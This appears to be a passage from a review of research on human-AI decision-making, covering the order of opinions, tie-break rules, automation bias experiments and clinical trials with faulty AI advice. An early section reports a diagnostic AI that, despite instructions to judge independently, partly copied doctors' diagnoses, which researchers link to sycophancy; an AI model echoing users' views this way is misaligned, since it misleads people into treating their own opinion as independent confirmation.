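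The difference between the two orders was too small to distinguish from chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. The trial therefore can't show that order is unimportant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference, but this was a secondary comparison. The researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory.

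Everett and colleagues suggest that doctors who read the AI's analysis first anchored on it. The trial didn't measure this directly, but it would fit the results. The AI scored higher than doctors working without it, so anchoring on its answers would usually improve theirs, but it would do harm when the AI was wrong. That is why other trials plant errors in the advice. Even without planted errors, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in the AI-second group fell in 12 cases after the doctors consulted the AI, though they rose in 52.

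The researchers also found evidence that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but in the AI-second group those answers were already in its input. During the trial, the person running the sessions noticed signs that the AI wasn't following this instruction. The team then sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, covering two of the six patients.

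The researchers compared the AI's analyses with the first answers of doctors in the AI-second group. When the AI had received a doctor's answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases (14 of 29). For comparison, the researchers matched the AI's lists from the AI-first group with answers from doctors it had never seen, and all three diagnoses appeared in only 3% (one case). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The analysis was post hoc and small, and the researchers used another language model to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing. But the difference in diagnoses is large even for a sample of this size.

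The AI listed five diagnoses, so when it repeated all three of the doctor's, it had room for only two of its own. A doctor who finds her diagnoses on the list may believe a second opinion has confirmed them, although the AI partly copied them from her. This is the double counting described in the last section. Nearly all the doctors in the AI-second group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues connect the AI's behaviour with sycophancy. Whatever the cause, designers could prevent this copying by having the software produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers, instead of instructing it to ignore them.

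A doctor made the final decision in both groups, so the trial compares two human-led arrangements. The order of opinions changes who influences whom. In the AI-second group, the doctor gave the AI her opinion before it advised her.

### Independent answers and a tie-break

Both kinds of anchoring disappear if the person and the AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. Berger and colleagues call their version of this the *hybrid confirmation tree*. It is the tie-break arrangement from the last section, in which a second person, also judging independently, decides only if the first person and the AI disagree.

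When there are only two possible answers, this procedure is a majority vote among two people and an AI, with a third vote only if the first two disagree. Nobody leads in the usual sense, because the AI can't settle a case without the support of at least one person, and the first person can't overrule the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found in colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they formed every possible pair from the people who had judged it without AI advice and worked out what the rule would have decided. They then compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received advice from the same AI.

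The rule was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It was about ten points more accurate when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because tie-breakers often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those two differences stayed the same, the rule would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

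The researchers made a further 16 comparisons with people who had received an explanation or information about the AI's accuracy. The tie-break rule did better in 11 of these and worse in three. All three came from a study in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so asking one of them to break a tie was little better than chance.

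The rule needs a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about a third on average. Over 1,000 cases, that means roughly 330 extra human judgments for about 45 more correct decisions, or about seven extra judgments for each. The extra work could be easily justified for cancer diagnosis but unreasonable for book reviews.

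It also makes the comparison somewhat unfair, since people with AI advice did not get a second person's opinion. Some of the gain may come from having more people rather than from keeping their answers independent. A fairer test would let people with AI advice consult a colleague in the same share of cases.

The choice of tie-breaker matters more than the average gain suggests. In the five datasets where the same people worked both with and without AI advice, the researchers ranked them by their accuracy without it. For the bottom third, the rule was 17 points more accurate than AI advice if the tie-breaker came from the top third, but one point less accurate if the tie-breaker also came from the bottom third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors and the AI judge every case, and have senior doctors decide only the cases where the two disagree.

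### What happens when the automation fails

Engineers varied the division of authority long before these studies, and they paid more attention to what happens when the machine stops working. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, an early kind of AI that followed rules written by specialists. They compared five increasing levels of automation: the person worked without help; the system recommended a choice and the person decided; the system acted only with the person's consent; the system acted unless the person vetoed its choice; and the system acted without the person.

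When the expert system failed, people who had been working with full automation were slow to take over. They also understood the situation less well than people who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because people had gone from actively working on the problem to passively watching the system's solution. The image experiments couldn't detect this drawback of letting the machine lead, because their AI never broke down and nobody had to take over from it.

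*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind. More automation generally improved performance while the system worked, and tended to reduce people's workload. But it also worsened performance after a failure and reduced people's awareness of what was happening. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action.

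A system crosses that boundary when it recommends an action, even if a person makes the decision, so the boundary is different from the one between human-led and AI-led systems. By this evidence, a hospital that replaces a display of test results with a recommended treatment may make its doctors less prepared for a failure, even though they still decide on the treatment.

### Separating authority from everything else

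Changing who leads usually changes other things too. When Fügener and colleagues reversed the direction of delegation, they also changed whose confidence determined where each image went. The AI started with a delegation rule based on people's average accuracy, while people had to invent their own. The second experiment gave people a similar rule, which removed much of that difference, but they still scored almost ten points below the AI-led arrangement. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the AI's more useful confidence scores.

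Who held authority may have had very little effect on the results of the image experiments. A program could use both the person's certainty and the AI's score to assign each image, and it would divide the images the same way whether the organization called the person or the AI the leader. The experiments are good evidence for using the AI's confidence to divide up work, but they don't show that an AI makes a better leader.

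In a survey, a researcher can change who has the authority to decide and keep every other detail the same. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people rate descriptions of ways to choose a prison sentence or a meal plan. In half the descriptions, an AI model completely determined the outcome, and in the rest, a person made the final decision with the model's help. The descriptions also varied in other ways, including whether data scientists or automated software had built the model and whether information about its confidence was available.

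Whether a person or an AI decided affected ratings of trustworthiness, technical competence and how much people liked the process, but the effect depended on who had built the model and whether the model's confidence was available. The survey measured opinions about imaginary processes, and people could well prefer one that makes worse decisions.

An experimenter measuring how authority affects accuracy would need to give people and an AI the same cases, the same information and the same chance to see each other's answers. The groups would differ only in whose answer is final when the person and the AI disagree. Part of any difference in accuracy would arise because the two rules settle the same disagreements differently, and the experimenter could predict that part by applying the team-accuracy formula to the participants' answers. The rest would come from people behaving differently because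 they did or did not have final authority.

None of the experiments above measures that second part. Hemmer and colleagues came closest when they compared people who knew that an AI had assigned their images with people who didn't, and found no difference in accuracy. But those participants all had to label every image they received. A supervisor who watches an AI make decisions can stop paying attention for a long time without anything going wrong, and the work of Endsley and Kiris suggests that authority would have its largest effect in that situation.

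## Laboratory experiments with faulty AI advice

In most laboratory studies, experimenters plant errors in the output of a real or simulated system and record what people do with them, because they need to know which advice is bad to count how often people follow it. The approach comes from aviation research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who worked without it did better.

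*Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an experiment with 80 student volunteers, half of whom had a computer's help. An aided student could make an omission error by missing an event the computer failed to flag, or a commission error by following a recommendation that contradicted the instruments. The magazine reported that the aided students' response rates were far below those of students who had only the instruments. Aided students could wait for an alert, while the others had to keep reading the instruments to notice a problem.

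Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test with pilots of aircraft that have electronic cockpit displays. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other information, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check more. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected evidence that hadn't been there, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is unreliable.

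### Checking an AI's work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) studied office work that companies now often give to AI. They showed 2,784 participants tables from corporate reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with the values an AI had extracted. Participants could accept each value or flag it as wrong. In the first three tables, the AI's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy.

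The typing requirement led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong values. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the early suggestions made a meaningful difference. A person's attitude to AI, which some participants had reported in a survey a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance, ahead of any demographic characteristic. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong values.

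The typing result is stronger evidence about causes than the scepticism result, because the researchers controlled who had to type but couldn't control who was sceptical, and sceptics may also read tables more carefully. The typing result still has two possible explanations. Participants may have looked less hard because finding an error would mean more work, or they may have seen the error and accepted it anyway. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, because participants accepted the value in both cases.

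A developer can use these records to train the next version of the AI. Suppose the AI gets 10 values in 100 wrong, and the checkers catch seven of the errors without rejecting anything correct. The other three enter the training data as values that a person has verified. An engineer who scores the AI against those records will also conclude that it is 93% accurate, when it is actually 90% accurate. The checkers had the final say over each value, but they become advisers to the AI-led system that learns from their verdicts, and the errors they pass on to it came from the AI.

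Asking more people to check the same suggestions might not solve this, since they could all be inclined to accept the same wrong value. A developer could instead have people extract a random sample of values without seeing the AI's answers, and compare the results. She could also ask checkers only to flag errors and have someone else type the corrections. Training data must include the corrected values, but the experiment suggests that checkers flag fewer errors when they also have to correct them.

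### Identifying aircraft

Participants in the emissions study saw the AI's answer from the start. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked people to answer before they saw any advice, which let the researchers record when advice changed someone's mind. They tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

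Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wing and tail shapes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing. They analyzed errors only in the five easier rounds, in which all identifying features were at least partly visible.

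When the AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Both pairs of figures include people whose first answer was wrong, so the rate of switching to wrong advice must have been higher among people who started with the right answer.

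The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and it concludes that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. The numbers don't support this conclusion. Most of the cadets' supposed rejections were probably rounds in which they already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. About half of their 516 rounds should have contained correct advice, so the 229 rejections counted would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly 90% of the time they received it. But a cadet can reject correct advice only if her first answer was wrong, and cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right.

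Participants changed their answers about as often whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with an analyst's, while members of the public switched in 12.1% with AI advice and 11.1% with an analyst's. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison between AI and analyst is more reliable than the rates themselves. If people defer to a human analyst just as readily, some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

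Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the teammate as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but by design the advice was no more likely to be right when the description was favourable.

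The study can't show that military training made the cadets more resistant to bad advice. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience with AI in between. The cadets were also far better at the task. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than a coin toss, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this. The cadets were volunteers from one course, fewer than half of those invited, and none had yet served as an officer. Since everyone who could revise an answer had received advice, the experiment couldn't measure omission errors.

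### The same accuracy with different errors

Counting correct answers can hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Suppose two analysts, Laura and Sergio, each examine 100 files, 50 of which belong to a suspect. Laura misses 20 of the suspect's files and wrongly attributes 10 others to him. Sergio misses 10 and wrongly attributes 20. Both classify 70 files correctly, but Sergio makes twice as many false accusations.

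In signal detection terms, Laura and Sergio are equally good at telling the suspect's files from the rest, with a *d′* of about 1.1, but Laura demands more evidence. Her threshold *c* is about 0.3, and Sergio's is about −0.3. This threshold applies to the evidence in the case itself, whereas the earlier model applied it to the AI's advice.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a shift in 290 online participants in Britain. Each person judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. They did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. Some had no help, some saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group had the tools but no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

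The groups differed significantly in their thresholds for saying that a theme was present, but not in overall accuracy. People without help had a threshold of about 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to say so. A recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who had only the tools had roughly the same threshold as those without help, but spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

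Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". It is hard to see, but that doesn't mean it is harmful. Even with an explanation, people remained cautious, with a threshold of about 0.8. Whether they should have been less cautious depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 58 people in each, there could still have been a real difference.

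The researchers add that experts are as susceptible as novices. They base this on the finding that people who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no more stable. However, the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about a forensic analyst with twenty years' experience.

### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy for automation bias is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments with an invented disease, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). Participants diagnosed the disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. The AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but was wrong about every sample with one particular 60–40 mix of colours. The software then turned the AI off, and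 participants classified 25 more samples.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong or that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used 198 and 243 people recruited online, some of whom read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows the share of errors on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figure for the second experiment is the average of two groups of nearly equal size.

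| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

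In the first two experiments, the information people received accounted for only about 4% of the variation in their errors. The general warning cut errors by about 12 points in the second experiment but by only three in the third, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The average reduction across those two experiments was about eight points, whereas the third experiment implies that the AI had added about 30. A warning is worth having because it takes almost no effort, but most of the errors the AI adds remain.

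Some people continued to make the AI's mistake after it was turned off, although the correct rule was simple and they had practised it. Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people from this. With the AI off, only the unwarned participants made significantly more errors than those who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, which weakens the evidence for protection.

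Longer training can reduce some errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the automation missed it. Training people to doubt recommendations doesn't help them notice a problem when the automation gives no recommendation. The study also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Adding a second reviewer, as the EU's rule on biometric matches does, may therefore not reduce errors, though those reviewers work separately, while a crew shares displays and conversation.

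### Deciding before seeing the advice

A stronger measure is to make people commit to an answer first. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments on over-reliance, several of which tested this. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were given simple explanations, and did about as well when the AI was right. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

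In two experiments, with 80 and 160 participants, Agudo and colleagues asked people to assess whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But a person who writes down an answer first may cling to it when the AI is right, as some of the medical studies in the review found.

In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 people, those who had longer to study the problem before seeing the AI's suggestion relied more on their own judgment. Those who had less time to decide after seeing it stayed closer to the AI's answer. An employer who requires staff to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, but gives them only a few seconds, may therefore gain very little.

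The main practical obstacle to using designs that reduce overreliance on AI is that people don't like them. Buçinca's participants trusted and preferred the simpler designs, although those designs led them to accept more wrong suggestions. A company that chooses between two designs by asking users which they like could easily pick the worse one.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let people see when an AI's reasoning is poor. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, as Vicente and Matute note. This could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others.

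Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found signs that explanations can both reduce and increase reliance on wrong AI advice. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. They measured how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this was directly associated with fewer such switches. But it also made people trust the AI's competence more and assign it more of the responsibility for the decision, and both were associated with more switches to wrong advice. They found no comparable effects when the AI was right.

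This fits Benk and Miller's finding that a recommendation with an explanation moved people's thresholds further than a recommendation alone. Matschak and colleagues' account of why it happens is less certain. They assigned explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, so some other difference between people could have produced both the trust and the switching.

Explanations seem more likely to help when they make the answer easy to check. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against what they gain from it, so an easy explanation is most useful on a hard task. A person can trace a proposed route through a maze to see whether it hits a wall, but a list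 of features that raised an estimated price may sound reasonable even if the price is wrong. In a study of hiring decisions with 1,403 people, Cecil and colleagues found that complicated explanations added to the mental load and made the information harder to process.

### Too much trust or too little effort

People might accept wrong advice because they trust the AI too much or because checking its advice takes effort. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds to check a value can expect to spend five minutes for each error she finds if she believes that one value in ten is wrong, and 25 minutes if she believes that one in fifty is. The first explanation concerns her belief about the error rate, and the second concerns the time each check takes. Under either explanation, she would check less when the system looks reliable, so evidence that people rely more on reliable systems doesn't show which explanation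 is right.

Romeo and Conti conclude that trust and task complexity are the main influences. In one of the 35 studies they reviewed, trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in dermatologists' reliance. They also cite work that treats over-reliance as a way of saving mental effort, and they recommend getting users to check more instead of simply making AI more transparent. Their review alone can't settle the question, because it treats automation bias and complacency as the same thing, and the most common measure in its studies was agreement with wrong advice, which doesn't show whether a person looked at the other evidence.

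The emissions experiment is more informative because Beck and colleagues changed both effort and early impressions of the AI. Having to type more made people accept more errors. Starting with three tables full of mistakes, which should have lowered trust in the AI, made no meaningful difference. This favours effort as the explanation, although the effect of the bad start may have worn off as people saw more suggestions. Romeo and Conti also report an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because the bonus should have made checking more worthwhile. It had no effect, though perhaps it was too small.

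Most participants in Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the AI's error rate at between 19% and 24%, when it was about 17%. In the third experiment, they still followed the AI on about a third of the samples it got wrong, although people who never had the AI found those samples easy. They knew roughly how often it failed, but not all of them had worked out which samples it got wrong. That requires comparing the AI's label with the cells on each sample, and relying on the label saves that effort. Participants who followed the bad advice more also reported more trust, but they reported it after the task and may have done so to justify having relied on the AI.

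The evidence that effort causes errors is stronger than the evidence that trust does. Experimenters have changed how much work checking takes and seen behaviour change, whereas most of the evidence on trust is correlational, and warnings meant to reduce trust have had modest and inconsistent effects. Trust still helps predict who will miss errors, as the attitude survey did in the emissions study. The usual name for the problem, "over-reliance", makes it sound like a fault in the user's attitude. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the term for this reason and pointed out that training, a popular response, doesn't address all the causes.

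### What the laboratory does to the estimates

The size of these effects depends heavily on the errors that researchers plant. The AI was wrong about half the time in the aircraft study, 30% of the time in the word puzzles and 17% in the tissue experiments. People are more cautious when errors are frequent. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would accept a rare mistake from an accurate system.

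Frequent AI errors in these experiments also exaggerate the total harm. In the third tissue experiment, unwarned participants with the AI made errors on 35% of the hard samples it got wrong, compared with 4% for people without it. On the mirror-image samples, which the AI got right, they made errors on 3%, compared with 13%. The experimenters had the AI give wrong advice on half of the samples of these two types. If they had chosen less than about a quarter, and people had behaved the same way, the AI would have reduced errors overall.

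Experimenters also often plant errors in cases that people find easy. Real AI systems tend to fail where people fail too, as in the data of Berger and colleagues, so their errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones. These errors also do less additional harm, because the person might have got the case wrong without the AI.

Low stakes could have biased the results in either direction. Vicente and Matute's online participants earned about £1.30 for a roughly 13-minute task. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of a course, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody. Professionals have more reason to be careful, but they also face deadlines and hundreds of similar cases. Romeo and Conti found no good evidence that higher risk reduces automation bias, and neither offering checkers a bonus nor holding pilots accountable made a clear difference.

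Online participants differ from professionals mainly in knowing less. Romeo and Conti identify professional experience as the most important protection against automation bias, though it doesn't eliminate the bias. Studies of novices therefore probably overstate how often specialists accept obvious mistakes. But a fifteen-minute experiment can't reproduce the complacency of someone who has used a reliable system for a year, because the advice is new to participants and they still have some reason to examine it.

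## Trials with doctors given faulty AI advice

Doctors should be harder to mislead than most laboratory participants because they know their tasks far better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a newly developed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

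| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers, not an AI, chose the suggestions and the error rate, and Sánchez notes that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors. The study also had no readings without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade site Diagnostic Imaging. Part of the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists may therefore reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from incorrect ones.

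In a later study described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. These misses are omission errors, and the eye movements suggest that complacency contributed to them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

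### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a trial in which doctors could choose whether to read the AI's advice, unlike the radiologists, who were always shown it. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

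The 22 physicians in the comparison group received unmodified, error-free recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations that the other 22 received for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The comparison group averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference reported in the preprint was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The researchers also scored the physicians' top diagnosis separately, with half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to the trial's entry on MedPath. On this measure, the comparison group averaged 90.5% and the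 group with faulty advice 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but ChatGPT's advice had errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians with faulty advice scored about 62% on the cases with errors, 23 points below the comparison group. But some may have noticed a mistake and then trusted ChatGPT less on the cases where it was right, so part of the gap could come from those cases.

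The trial can't show how much worse these physicians did than they would have without AI, because the comparison group had good advice. If physicians without AI would have scored 75% on the three cases, about ten of the 23 points would be the missed benefit of good advice, and 13 would be harm from the errors. If they would have scored only 62%, the errors did no harm, and all 23 points would be missed benefit.

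The trial could not test whether training reduces errors because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had received it. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the errors, but physicians without it might have made more.

### A traffic light on each answer

The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). This time all 72 physicians, again trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of six cases. The groups differed only in what accompanied the recommendations.

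Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light-style signal. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which helped. The case ratings are the more likely explanation, because the benchmark figure was the same for right and wrong recommendations, and because general warnings had only modest effects in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments.

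The ratings may work less well on mistakes that language models make on their own. The researchers had written these errors into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make them too. If all four models gave the same wrong diagnosis for a rare disease, the physician would see a green light next to it and might count that as independent confirmation.

### Gains and losses in the same study

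In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with an AI system's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Trials that plant errors in half the cases provide little evidence about how doctors respond to an AI that is usually right. Their system, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own.

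Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table breaks down the 736 decisions, using counts that follow from those in the paper.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. CORA's advice was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. When physicians started with a wrong answer and CORA's advice was right, they adopted it 64% of the time. They resisted wrong advice 65% of the time when they had started with the right answer.

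Rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting incorrect advice, leaving 61 answers wrong that CORA had right. CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so physicians would have scored about five points higher by accepting all its advice. In the signal detection model, their threshold for accepting advice was nearly neutral, and a more lenient one would have served them better.

Doctors' rejection of correct advice may also explain an earlier result that Sánchez describes. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure how often physicians dismissed correct suggestions, so this explanation remains untested.

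Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. The last row of the table suggests that this effect was small, because none of the 44 initially wrong answers improved when CORA was also wrong. Those questions were probably harder than average, though.

### Evidence that looks convincing

Physicians were more likely to change their minds when they thought CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, and 34% otherwise. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA, and in 8 of 23 if at least one did.

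Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage discussed the right disease but lacked the fact needed to answer the question. However, the researchers didn't vary the quality of the passages, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied what accompanied the advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases and left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. A diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

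When the AI's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of assessments after seeing the list. They did so in 25% to 31% of assessments after seeing a diagnosis alone and in 30% after seeing step-by-step reasoning. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the AI, so these figures overstate its influence.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone, although the researchers conclude that the reasoning helps physicians catch errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced the reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% for a diagnosis alone). The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant advantage on cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

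### How the AI's error rate changes the balance

The figures from Chanda and colleagues can show what might happen with a better or worse AI. When CORA was right, physicians' accuracy rose from 73.4% to 89.6%, a gain of about 16.1 points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52.2% to 33.7%, a loss of about 18.5 points. If *e* is the share of answers the AI gets wrong, the net effect in points is

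16.1 × (1 − *e*) − 18.5 × *e*

| AI's error rate | Where this rate occurred | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hypothetical | +14.4 points |
| 12.5% | CORA | +11.8 points |
| 30% | Mammography study, after the first ten images | +5.8 points |
| 50% | Qazi and colleagues' faulty-advice group | −1.2 points |

If physicians treated the AI's advice the same way at every error rate, the AI would help on balance as long as it was wrong less than about 47% of the time. But they would probably notice an AI that was wrong half the time and follow it less.

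The break-even point also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. Physicians had already given a wrong answer to nearly half the questions that CORA got wrong, so its advice couldn't make them lose a right answer on those. Planted errors often fall on questions that physicians find as easy as the rest. If CORA's mistakes had done so, and physicians had still given up right answers at the same rate, each mistake would have lowered their scores by about 26 points on average instead of 18.5. The AI would then do harm overall once its error rate passed about 38%.

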